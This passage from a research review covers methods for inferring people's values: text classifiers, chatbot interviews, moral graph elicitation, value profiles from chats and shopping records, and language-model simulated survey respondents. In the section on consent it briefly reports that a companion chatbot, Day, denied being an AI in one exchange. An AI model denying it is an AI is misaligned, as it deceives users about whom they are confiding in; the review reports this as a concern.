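The researchers tested this by using the annotators' existing labels in place of participants' answers. The program started with labels for 10% of the participants available for training and received labels for another 39 in each round. The researchers compared their strategy with choosing participants at random and with uncertainty sampling, a common technique that picks the texts whose labels the program predicts with the least confidence.

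All three approaches improved at about the same rate and neared the program's best score of 0.64 once about 30% of the available reasons had labels. With about 15% labelled, uncertainty sampling produced slightly worse value rankings than the other two, but the gap was too small to support a conclusion. The targeted strategy showed no clear advantage over picking people at random.

Liscio and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The value rankings depend mostly on how well the program labels the reasons, and it labelled them about equally well under all three approaches. The gap between a person's two rankings may also be a poor guide to whom to ask, since large gaps were common in these data. They also found that the strategy tended to pick people who had given fewer reasons than average. When someone gives few reasons, most values tie in the ranking from reasons, which puts it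 far from the ranking from choices, but the program can probably learn little from a participant with one short reason. In a real consultation, the strategy could also favour unusual or careless answers. Because the test only supplied correct labels, it could not show whether questions would help people whose choices and reasons really conflict.

The finding that labelling 30% of the reasons is nearly enough is more useful than the strategy. That is about 870 reasons, or 18 to 35 hours of labelling at Kaptein's two rates. If a consultation with 30,000 participants needed no more than that, labelling would take about as long as in Súdwest-Fryslân, instead of 1,500 hours. Labelling would then be part of the set-up. Organisers could choose the reasons to label at random.

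### Recognising more values in other kinds of text

A municipality could avoid even this work if a general classifier recognised values in any text. Researchers compare such programs in the ValueEval tasks, public competitions with shared data. *EAVIT* (2025) traces the field to a set of about 5,000 arguments labelled with Schwartz's values in 2022. By 2024 the task was to label single sentences instead. According to *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), the best English system that year decided in successive steps to avoid finding values where there were none.

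The 2024 data contain about 74,000 sentences labelled for 19 values, and *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) reports that only about half express any value. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used these data to compare fairly small models trained on the labelled sentences with general language models that received definitions of the values but no examples.

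They used macro-F1, which averages the scores for the separate values so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Program | Text | Values | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobBERT, trained on labelled reasons | Reasons from the energy consultation | 5 | 0.63 |
| Best trained model in Yeste and Rosso's study | News articles and manifestos | 19 | 0.31 |
| Best language model without examples in that study | News articles and manifestos | 19 | 0.24 |

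The newer programs score lower mainly because their task is harder. Yeste and Rosso's programs had to identify values in journalists' sentences that don't name any, and to distinguish, for example, caring for people close to oneself from concern for everyone. In the energy consultation, participants wrote specifically to explain a choice, and the researchers kept only the most common values. Kaptein's early program, which tried to identify all 18 values in that consultation, scored only about 0.3.

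Some values remained very difficult to detect. No program in Yeste and Rosso's study scored above 0.18 for humility, independent thought or avoiding upsetting others. A system that ranked a person's values by counting a program's labels would rank these values too low whenever the program missed them.

Giving the trained models the whole document raised their scores slightly, by 0.025 to 0.038, but generally made the language models worse. Adding short explanations of the values raised scores slightly for both kinds of model, by 0.013 to 0.030. Randomly chosen explanations worked almost as well as relevant ones for the trained model tested, but the language model tested needed explanations relevant to the sentence.

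Explanations can also mislead. In one document, a text about the security of society helped a program label a minister's remark on immigration correctly. The same text led the program to assign that value to a remark about handling irregular arrivals, where the annotators had found only respect for rules.

These scores are not an upper limit for language models, because Yeste and Rosso tested three open models from 2024 and 2025 and gave them no labelled examples. Stronger models, or a few examples in the instructions, might narrow the gap or reverse it. In a study by Epstein and colleagues, training GPT-4o on only 600 posts raised its correlation with individual raters from 0.17 to 0.29.

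Recognizing values more accurately would still not show whether a value counts for or against an option. The annotators in Súdwest-Fryslân labelled only values that supported a choice, so a resident's complaint that an option would ruin the landscape had no label of its own. The ValueEval data distinguish values presented in a text as attained from those presented as constrained, but both 2026 studies that used these labels merged the two.

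Yeste and Rosso intend their classifiers for research on large bodies of text and discourage people from using them to profile individuals. They also see a use in assistants that recognise what a user cares about, if people can inspect the predictions. In the energy consultation, that would mean showing each participant the labels on about four short reasons and letting her correct the labels.

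## Can a language model do the interviewer's work?

The analysts who read the Dutch energy consultation could not ask residents what they had meant. A language model in the moderator's role can reply with a question immediately, in thousands of conversations at once. Researchers have also used models in the analyst's role, to estimate people's values from ordinary chats or purchase records without asking about them.

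### From a slogan to a values card

The chatbot interviews funded by one of OpenAI's 2023 grants are part of a method called moral graph elicitation. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) report trying it with 500 Americans, a sample that matched the population on age, sex and political affiliation.

Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. In another, a parent asked how to deal with a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework. The third was about the weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants then told GPT-4 what a chatbot should consider when it answers.

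People often begin with a slogan or a rule. GPT-4 might respond with a question about what good thing the rule protects, when they last acted on it, or whom they admire for living by it. It continues with questions about what they paid attention to when they made such choices, and keeps only the criteria that matter to them for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion counts as a value.

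GPT-4 writes up the result as a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to, which the participant can edit. The paper shows three cards about honesty: one on admitting the limits of one's evidence, one on choosing words that others won't misunderstand, and one on saying what one really feels. Each card states what to look for in an answer, so it contains part of its own grounding.

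About 97% of participants got a card, and the median time for the whole process was 15 minutes. Human interviewers would have needed about 125 hours for 500 sessions of that length, and 250,000 hours for a million. The software used about 35,000 tokens (word fragments) per participant, which would cost about 18 cents at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. People still had to choose the three questions and write GPT-4's instructions.

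The format leaves out some priorities. GPT-4 looks for criteria that a person wants to honour or cherish, so a father who mainly wants to avoid another quarrel about homework will probably get a card that describes a nobler aim. Schwartz's questionnaire at least covers pleasure and power directly.

### Which value is wiser?

The second part of the method compares values. GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value makes the old one unnecessary in that context, because it clarifies what mattered about the old value or balances it with other concerns. For example, participants agreed that helping people put their own understanding into words was wiser than giving them a list of viewpoints.

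If most of those who judge a pair agree, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second. These arrows form the "moral graph". To find the best value for a context, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages. An arrow from a highly ranked value raises another value's rank more than an arrow from a low-ranked one does.

Suppose ten people say that value A is wiser than B, and six say that D is wiser than A. A simple count puts A first. PageRank with its usual settings puts D first, with 47% of the total score to A's 34% and B's 18%, because D benefits from the support for A. This ranking makes sense only if people who prefer D to A would also prefer D to B. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research.

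The trial produced a graph of 85 values connected by 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position in the graph. The researchers also ran two consultations with equivalent samples on Polis, the voting website used for Collective Constitutional AI. Their method scored higher on every legitimacy question they considered relevant. This is encouraging, but the scores may be higher simply because people enjoy a personal conversation more than voting on a list of statements.

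The stories are the weakest part because they work as leading questions. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and each participant saw only three stories. The graph contained just one small cycle (where A beats B, B beats D and D beats A), which the researchers take as a sign of coherence. But if most of GPT-4's proposed changes follow its own bias, the graph will have few cycles even when participants agree with nearly everything. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of model bias and suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' chats. A simpler check would be to show half the participants an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction. If those participants also agreed with their story, the graph's arrows would be weak evidence of which values people consider wiser.

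Participants also saw six cards and chose the ones they thought wise for their question. They chose 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. The researchers conclude that the cards generalise to new situations. The result also fits badly with their view that values are highly contextual, since it suggests that a card written for a homework dispute suits a question about abortion as well as a card written for that question. However, the software had preselected cards that resembled each participant's own, so the test is weak evidence for either view.

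The graph does not contain individual priorities, which is its main limitation for a system that needs them. Its 85 values make 3,570 pairs, and its 100 arrows cover less than 3% of them. Each participant contributed a card, a few selections and three opinions about stories. Like Axies, the method finds the values that matter in a context. It then combines people's judgements without estimating how each person ranks the values.

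### Twelve hundred and fifty interviews

Anthropic (2025) used its Claude model for a larger series of interviews about AI at work. A tool called Anthropic Interviewer questioned 1,250 people (1,000 from a range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals) for about 10 to 15 minutes each. It did about 208 to 313 hours of interviewing in total, without a human interviewer.

The tool first drafted an interview plan, and human researchers edited it. After the interviews, a researcher worked with the tool to analyse the transcripts, and separate software counted how many people had mentioned each theme. The human work was therefore mostly before and after the interviews. Anthropic does not report how many hours it took.

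Follow-up questions can reveal a conflict that a tick-box questionnaire would miss. All 125 creative professionals said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many then described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

The interviewer's instructions also contained Anthropic's hypotheses about each group. A human interviewer who knows what the employer expects may steer people towards it, and a model might do the same in every interview. Researchers could keep the hypotheses out of the instructions, or use different versions with randomly assigned groups and compare the answers. Anthropic published the transcripts, so outsiders can look for leading questions.

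An interview conducted by a language model still relies on self-report, so the old objection to surveys, that people's answers don't match their behaviour, applies to it too. In these interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as helping them with tasks, and 35% as doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's separate data on actual conversations with Claude, the shares were 47% for helping and 49% for doing. The gap does not prove that participants misjudged themselves, because the two samples differed and people may rework Claude's output after a chat ends.

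Neither study had human interviewers question a comparable group, so neither shows whether people tell a machine more or less than they would tell a person. The moderation experiment suggested earlier could test this by adding a third group that talks to a model, alongside the people who rank values alone and those who first attend a moderated session.

### A month of small talk

An interview may also be unnecessary if people already talk to chatbots every day. For *AI and My Values*, 20 people in their twenties chatted with a bot called Day about their jobs, friends and hobbies. Day had instructions to talk like a good friend, with no mention of values. On average, participants sent 159 messages over 24 days and spent 3.3 hours chatting. They also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, and a language model then used their chats to predict their answers.

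The model gave exactly the same answer in 30.1% of cases and came within one point, on the six-point scale, in 63.6%. The second figure sounds better than it is, because two sets of completely random answers would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. The results for single values show the problem more clearly. (The published percentages fit 63 answers per value, or 21 people, although the study reports 20.)

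| Value | Within one point | Agreement, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Wealth | 49% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 54% | 0.08 |
| Avoiding public shame | 51% | 0.07 |
| Independent thought | 75% | 0.01 |

For independent thought, the model's scores were usually close to participants' ratings but did not distinguish between participants. This is probably because most participants rated it highly and the model gave nearly everyone a high score. Similarly, the overall rank correlation of about 0.58 may partly reflect that most people care more about friends than about power, since the researchers calculated it from aggregated values.

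Some of the model's errors are easy to understand. One participant mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab, and the model inferred that wealth mattered little to him. He had rated it 5 out of 6, and the model gave it a 2. Another described feeling embarrassed to exist, so the model gave her a 6 for avoiding public shame. She had given it a 3 because she doesn't much care what others think of her.

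Recognising a value in a single statement seems easier than judging how much the person cares about it. Ye and colleagues, who study the values of language models themselves, report that a trained model matches psychologists' judgements about 90% of the time. But even if a model interprets a remark about a kebab correctly, the remark does not show how much the speaker cares about money.

The model also tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. The researchers recommend regularly correcting its estimate of each value against people's own reports. Someone would have to keep giving questionnaires to a sample of users.

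Nobody had to interpret the roughly 3,000 messages by hand, but participants spent more than three hours chatting. The questionnaire took only a few minutes and needs no interpretation either. Reading chats therefore saves work only if the conversations would have happened anyway.

### Does it work in other languages?

Participants came from 15 cultural backgrounds, and some chatted in Korean, Chinese or Italian. The model could write explanations in those languages, but sometimes it got a participant's opinion right in a style that didn't sound like them. For example, an Italian speaker noticed slang that she would never use. This would be embarrassing if the model wrote emails in her name, but it matters less if the model only has to estimate her priorities.

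The study had too few speakers of each language to show whether its estimates were less accurate in some languages than in others. Klingefjord and colleagues say their method is also untested in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. A language model removes most of the translation work that Schwartz's questionnaires required, but researchers still need to check that equal scores mean the same thing in every language. If a model detects politely worded disagreement in English but misses it in Korean, it may wrongly rate Korean speakers as valuing conformity more than English speakers do.

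### Would people accept any portrait?

Most participants in moral graph elicitation felt well represented, and 13 of the 20 people who chatted with Day were convinced afterward that AI can understand human values. This approval is hard to interpret because people tend to accept vague, pleasant descriptions of themselves that would fit almost anyone, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect.

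*AI and My Values* included a partial test. A language model answered five questions on each participant's behalf, for instance about the responsibilities of the wealthy. It wrote four versions of each answer, and participants rated how much each one resembled them without knowing its source. On a scale from 0% (not like me at all) to 100% (very much like me), the averages were:

| What the model used | Resemblance |
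|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The supposed opposite of the participant | 35% |

Answers written from random values still reached the middle of the scale, and some participants said they rated them fairly well because the answers were nice or general. A portrait that contains no information about the person can therefore score about halfway up the scale.

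The 22-point gap between the questionnaire version and the random version is more informative, because the model that wrote the questionnaire version had seen only 19 scores and none of the chats, so it could not have won people over by copying their style. Participants must have recognised something about their values. More than three hours of chats added only four points, and part of that gain may have come from style.

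Flattery could still explain some of the gap. One participant agreed that his "opposite" was accurate, but wondered whether the portrait made him look dumb. People may reject a portrait because it is unflattering rather than inaccurate. A stricter test would show each participant their own portrait and one written from another participant's real scores, so that both described a real person's values.

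Participants also compared two charts of their values without knowing where each came from. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart based on their questionnaire answers to the one the model had inferred from their chats. The other five chose the model's chart for various reasons. One had misread some of the questions, and another thought that, as a Korean, she had picked too many answers in the middle of the scale.

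The model's explanations could also change people's minds. The model had mistaken one man's silence about national security for indifference. When he read its explanation that this was "not really something I think about", he seemed to accept it as true. A user who reviews a profile to correct it may instead agree with the model's mistake, which weakens the case for letting people check their own labels.

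The researchers suggest that a chatbot should ask for the user's own view first, then show evidence for and against its estimate, say how uncertain that estimate is, and link to the messages it used. They did not test these safeguards, but asking first takes almost no effort and records what the user thought before reading the explanation.

### What does a purchase reveal?

A shop can build such profiles without conversations. *Behavior2Value* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used anonymised records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao to infer what buyers cared about. Each of its 5,440 cases covers one purchase and everything the buyer did in the same product category during the preceding day, such as searching, reading reviews and looking for coupons. The average case contains 341 actions.

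No suitable list of values for online shopping existed, so the researchers made one. Language models extracted candidates from Amazon reviews, and psychologists reduced them to 30 values, 28 of which were used as labels. The values include price sensitivity, convenience, trust in brands and concern about risk. A written protocol then specified which actions support each value, which count against it, and how to tell similar values apart.

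GPT-5.4 first condensed each case into a short summary. A second set of programs scored the summary from 0 to 3 on each item in the protocol and took a weighted average for each value. Suppose a buyer compared many prices (weight 2, score 3) and looked briefly for coupons (weight 1, score 1). The raw score for price sensitivity is (2 × 3 + 1 × 1) ÷ 3 = 2.33. If the buyer's average across all values is 0.8, subtracting it gives a final score of 1.53. Researchers centre scores from Schwartz's questionnaires in the same way. The subtraction stops a very active buyer from appearing to value everything.

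Three psychology experts labelled 1,000 cases from scratch and settled their disagreements by discussion. The programs chose the same main value as the experts in 86.7% of these cases. For the 4,896 cases used for training and tuning, people reviewed and corrected the programs' labels. Hou and colleagues do not report the hours, but if each person spent five minutes on each case, the experts would have needed 250 hours and the reviewers about 408. As with the questionnaires, most of this work is set-up.

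The researchers then trained a small language model to do the labelling. For each value, it classifies a summary as supporting the value, failing to support it, or containing too little evidence to tell. They tested it on 544 of the cases the experts had labelled.

| Measure | Trained model | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Main value correct | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| Main value among its top two | 84.2% | 78.1% |
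| Macro-F1 for all values | 0.615 | 0.417 |

The trained model was much better at finding the less common values. On the main value, it was ahead by only about 11 cases, which could easily be due to chance. If 65.2% and 86.7% are comparable, it also did much worse than the larger set of programs that had drafted the labels, although it is presumably much cheaper to run.

The option to answer "too little evidence" guards against the mistake about national security that the model made when reading Day's chats. In the shopping study, removing this option lowered the accuracy for the main value from 65.2% to 60.3%. Shopping behavior, like installing solar panels, can have different motives. People may read reviews because they worry about risk or because they enjoy reading about headphones.

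The experts could not know which motive was right, because nobody asked the shoppers. They apparently worked from GPT-5.4's summaries, so both they and the trained model lacked any detail the summaries left out. Their agreement with the model shows that it interprets purchases much as three psychologists would, but is weaker evidence about what the shoppers valued.

### From shopping to moral values

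Most of the labels Hou and colleagues describe have little to do with morality. Someone who looks for coupons may be poor, and a search for quick delivery does not show how the buyer ranks fairness against safety. A purchase is better evidence of a moral value when the buyer gives something up for that value, for instance by paying more for coffee from a producer who treats workers well, though even then the buyer may just prefer the taste.

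Each label also describes one purchase rather than one person. A parent may care mostly about risk when buying a car seat and mostly about price when buying socks. To estimate that parent's priorities, a researcher would need data on many purchases in which the same values conflicted.

How much this matters depends on the system. Designers of a route planner could learn something from shoppers' price sensitivity and desire for convenience, since travellers make similar trade-offs between cost, time and comfort, but a ministry deciding on visits to nursing homes could learn almost nothing from how the residents shop.

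### Who agreed to the profile?

An interviewer who asks about values has to tell people that an interview is taking place, while a program that reads their old chats or purchases does not. After their month with Day, 14 of the 20 participants said they had not felt uneasy about seeing their conversations analysed, but 17 worried about companies building value profiles. One participant said Day had seemed like a person but "was taking notes" in the background. In one published exchange, Day denied being an AI.

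All 20 participants had signed consent forms, but the people they talked about had not. One participant discussed her mother's politics and another described his roommate's habits, so the chats contained evidence about the values of people outside the study. The researchers argue that users should be able to see what a system infers about them and others, limit it, and withdraw their permission. Users can do this only for themselves, so the mother and the roommate are unprotected unless the software ignores information about third parties.

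Hou and colleagues anonymised Taobao's records, which protects shoppers in the research dataset. But they want to make personalised services possible, and a shop would have to link the inferred values to individual customers again to personalise anything. Anthropic's approach was clearer because it asked participants for permission to analyse and publish their interviews, although someone who describes an unusual job in detail may be recognisable without a name.

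Designers can reduce the risk by storing less data. A route planner needs only a few weights, so it could estimate them on the driver's phone and then delete the conversation. The driver could not later check which remark led to which weight, unless the planner kept a short note she had approved.

### Is the questionnaire a fair yardstick?

*AI and My Values* judged the model partly by how well it predicted people's answers to a questionnaire, although critics fault questionnaires for ignoring context. This test is reasonable for a model meant to replace the questionnaire but poor for one meant to find out what people care about in a particular situation. The second kind of model would score lower for correctly detecting that someone's priorities change with the situation.

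The questionnaire answers also contain errors. Some participants misread items, and one hesitated over "secure and stable" because agreeing might make her sound like a Republican. The median reliability in this study was 0.72 for the questionnaire and 0.78 for the model's predictions. Two measures with those reliabilities could correlate at no more than about 0.75, even if they measured the same thing.

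Disagreement between a model's scores and a participant's own can be informative. One participant rated caring for nature at 5 on the questionnaire, but the model gave it a 2 based on what she talked about doing. She found the lower score fair because she cared about nature but did little for it. Neither score measures how much more she would pay for a train ticket to avoid flying.

A choice she has made in real life would show this better. As in the test suggested for the energy consultation, researchers could set aside some of each person's real decisions and test whether the questionnaire, the chats or both together predict them best. If the chats improved the predictions, designers would have a reason to collect them despite the privacy risks. Otherwise, an eight-minute form would predict decisions just as well and collect far less personal data.

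## Can simulated respondents replace surveyed people?

Some companies and researchers propose having a language model answer survey questions as a particular person would, so that the person doesn't have to fill in even an eight-minute form. If the model's answers matched the real driver's, a route planner's designers could question a simulated driver about thousands of trade-offs without taking any of the real driver's time.

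### Two ways to build a respondent

In demographic prompting, a researcher describes a type of person to the model and asks how that person would answer. The other design gives the model a particular person's past answers or interview transcript. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, built both kinds of respondents from a European survey of people aged 50 and over.

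The demographic prompts contain seven facts: country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status. Suppose the respondent is a married Frenchwoman of 58 with a job and an average income. The question is how likely she is to reach a certain age, and the possible answers run from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The model might pick 70, and would probably pick the same number for any other woman who fits the description.

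The second prompt adds about 175 of her answers to other questions, for example that she feels full of energy only "sometimes". It leaves out her answer to the question about life expectancy and asks the model to predict it. The model might now pick 50. (Both predictions are invented.)

When the model is given an interview, it has to find the relevant evidence in what the person said. In a study described below, one participant mentioned being enrolled in school. A survey later asked whether participants had a supervisor at work, which the interview had not covered. The model could infer that a full-time student probably has no job and therefore no supervisor.

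In the retirement study, the respondents simulated from demographics alone gave opinions that clustered too closely around the average. They also answered too many finance questions correctly, while real people made mistakes or said they didn't know. Adding past answers reduced both problems but did not remove them. Several of the researchers work for the insurer AXA, and they warn that the results may not apply beyond retirement.

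### A thousand people and their simulations

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of interview-based agents, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They have since revised the paper with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The average transcript had 6,491 words.

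Participants also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality test, five games with real money and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. People don't always give the same answers twice, so this retest shows roughly how accurate any prediction could be. The table shows how often each method matched a person's first answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

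| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Short self-description by the participant | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic prompting did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between demographic prompting and the retest.

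The most quoted figure for this method, 85% accuracy, is less informative. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which presents a public dataset for building similar agents, cites it from the first version of the study. The figure is the agents' accuracy divided by people's consistency in their own answers. In the revised study, this ratio is 87% for agents built from interviews, but predicting the most common answer already gives 75%.

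The interviews could have been much shorter. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The games are a closer test for a system that acts on people's priorities, because players had to weigh their own gain against someone else's. Adding interviews and survey answers did not help agents predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents built from demographics were off by 0.27 on average, and those with interviews and survey answers by 0.29. Predicting the sample average for everyone was off by 0.28, while people's own choices on a retest differed from their first choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how these affect behaviour when money is at stake.

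Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### New questions, weaker results

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report a much less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used agents from the public dataset, each built from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation, and asked the agents the same questions.

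Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and those of their agents averaged only 0.20. The researchers also scored accuracy by how close the two answers were, where 1 means identical. The agents scored 0.748, demographic prompting 0.746 and random answers 0.629. The difference between the agents and demographic prompting could easily be due to chance, so using 500 answers per person barely improved accuracy. Those answers helped slightly in telling people apart, with a correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.145 for demographic prompting.

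Some of the errors concern values directly. The agents found targeted online advertising less intrusive than their human counterparts did, and they accepted algorithmic hiring more readily. A company that consulted such agents about privacy would hear fewer objections than its users would raise.

The two studies are hard to compare because they used different models and measures, but how closely the source material relates to the questions probably explains much of the difference in their results. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes from other answers to the same survey and from interviews on related subjects, while Peng and colleagues chose new subjects. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion would help little in predicting answers about exercise. Newer models may also help, although Peng and colleagues got no better results when they tried several others, including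 Gemini 3 Pro.

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested simulated respondents on current political questions. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 extended profiles of members of Pew's survey panel and compared the results with three surveys those members had answered. Over nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages were off by an average of 12 points. In April, for example, 34% of Americans approved of President Trump's performance, but 46% of the simulated respondents did. For about 28% of questions, the average error was more than 15 points.

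Cost also limited the simulation. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that the researchers simulated only 6,700 of the 8,512 people in the first survey because of the price of running the model.

### What do models answer when the questions are about values?

Studies of models' own values are another, less direct test. In the following studies, models answered for themselves, without a real person's profile. Their answers show which priorities a simulation may default to when it has little information about the person.

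Yamani and colleagues compared models' answers with those of the public and the AI practitioners in the earlier survey of responsible-AI values. They asked each of 23 models 50 times to pick the five most important of twelve values, and analysed the eight most consistent models in detail. These eight picked fairness in 99% of runs, safety in 98%, transparency in 97%, accountability in 94% and privacy in 88%, so about 95% of their picks went to the same five values. Safety, the public's most popular value, was in only 76% of people's top fives.

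Part of that uniformity arises because the researchers had kept the models that gave the most stable answers. But this doesn't explain which values the models picked. Their five matched the practitioners' top five exactly and left out performance, the public's second choice. Depending on the model, their rankings had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.88 with the practitioners' ranking and 0.37 to 0.53 with the public's.

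The models agreed with the public much more closely when they had to choose between two conflicting values in a specific setting, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.88. But their priorities shifted again when they ranked requirements for an actual piece of software. They had tended to put privacy and fairness before performance, but now ranked performance first or second in three of the four settings. The models in this study are also several generations old.

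A simulation may rank people's priorities correctly but give them the wrong weights. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) compared 75 models with 376 people on six priorities for AI, including performance, ethics and social good. Most models ranked the six in the same order as people did, but some exaggerated the differences between the priorities. Such exaggeration could easily change a decision. In the route example, a simulation that got the driver's ranking right but weighted efficiency four to one instead of two to one would send her through the city.

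The broadest comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers 106 models. Each model answered 242 questions from the World Values Survey in 625 invented situations, which varied the economy, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy. The researchers converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

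Most models were farther from the country they most resembled than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of that gap came from a difference in average values. The models also had too little variation, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the least varied national group. The researchers conclude that advanced models do not reflect the diversity of human values.

The conclusion about the average seems better supported than the one about diversity. One model's answers in 625 situations are more like one person's answers on 625 days than a whole country's answers, and a consistent person's answers would also vary little. The results were also uneven, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 varying more than twice as much as any other model in the published table. Giving each model thousands of real people's profiles would be a fairer test of whether it can represent a population.

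### The right average and the wrong people

Suppose four residents rate how much they agree that privacy should come before safety, on a scale from 1 to 5, and two simulations predict their answers.

| Resident | Real answer | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Jonas | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mira | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Omar | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both simulations get the average right. The first shows a town of moderates where there are two camps, so a council that relied on it might expect no conflict over a street camera. The second reproduces the two camps but puts every resident in the wrong one. A council that only wants to know how divided the town is could safely use the second simulation, but a personal assistant would make worse mistakes with it than with the first, because its predictions are off by 3 points on average instead of 1.5.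 Making simulated answers more varied helps someone who needs individual priorities only if the variation is assigned to the right people.

Simulated respondents' answers often vary less than people's. Peng and colleagues found this for 154 of the 164 outcomes in their studies. Park and colleagues found that the spread of simulated answers was 70% of the human spread when the prompts contained demographic information, and 87% when they contained interviews and survey answers.

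Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) shows how a single matching figure can mislead. Pew asked how well the phrase "stands up for what he believes in" describes Trump, and 38% of Americans and 39% of simulated respondents answered "very well". But 35% of Americans chose one of the two negative answers, while none of the simulated respondents did.

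### Pilots and missing answers

Defenders of simulation mostly don't claim that it can replace surveyed people. Park and colleagues say their results do not show that simulated answers can or should replace human ones. They want researchers to use simulations to try out more questions and study designs before collecting further human data.

For a values survey, that could mean running a draft past a thousand simulated respondents to find items that nearly everyone would answer alike. This check takes little effort, but it is unreliable if the simulated respondents disagree much less than real people do. Pilots for the responsible-AI survey showed that respondents didn't understand "non-maleficence". A simulation would be unlikely to reveal such a problem, because the model can define the word.

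Simulated pilots can also overestimate the size of an effect, which makes the planned study too small. In the five experiments by Park and colleagues, the effects found with the best prompted agents had a correlation of 0.92 with those found in people, but were typically 4.9 times as large. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so someone who planned a study from these simulations would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

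Using models to fill gaps in people's answers is more promising. In the responsible-AI survey, each person answered only 12 of 48 questions, and a model could use those answers to estimate the other 36. The best evidence that this might work is that agents built from survey answers were 69.3% accurate, although each was built from many more than 12 answers.

Filling gaps in a survey may not require a language model. Park and colleagues also trained an older kind of program, a set of decision trees, on demographics and survey answers. Unlike the agents, it could learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. It matched 72.6% of answers, almost the same as the best prompted agents. Anyone filling gaps in a survey always has other people's answers to the same question, so they should try the simpler program first.

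### Who gets misrepresented, and who can object?

Critics say that simulations turn groups into stereotypes. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) compares approval of Trump by party among surveyed and simulated respondents. In the April survey, 69% of Republicans and Republican leaners approved, compared with 5% of Democrats and Democratic leaners, a gap of 64 points. In the simulation, the figures were 88% and 8%, a gap of 80 points. A system that relied on this simulation for its Republican users' opinions would misjudge many of them.

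Simulated respondents overstate how strongly attitudes follow political ideology, but richer profiles reduce the problem. Park and colleagues found an average correlation between attitudes and ideology of 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 among simulations given only demographic prompts, and 0.38 among simulations given interviews and survey answers.

Findings also differ on whether simulations are less accurate for some groups. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education and higher incomes. Using simulations based on interviews and survey answers, Park and colleagues found accuracy gaps of 2.6 to 2.7 percentage points by education and income, no larger than the differences in how consistently the same groups answered on retest. However, only 2.3% of their participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%, so the study provides little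 evidence about the people most likely to be simulated inaccurately.

Better accuracy would not settle the objection about consent and standing. People asked to take a survey can refuse, and they can complain if the organisers misreport their answers. A demographic simulation generates answers for a 70-year-old widow without asking any widow, so nobody in the exchange could say that it had her priorities wrong. Pew Research Center makes a related point, calling asking real people "a core philosophical point of polling", even if AI learns to imitate their answers more accurately.

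Agents built from interviews at least begin with someone who agreed to talk. Park and colleagues' participants agreed to let researchers use their data only for academic work, and the team has not released the interviews. But a person who agrees to an interview has not agreed to every answer an agent later gives in their name. With a route planner, a driver could approve the agent's answers or switch it off. A resident whose agent took part in a vote on visits to nursing homes would need to see its answer before the votes were counted.

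### Correcting a simulation with real answers

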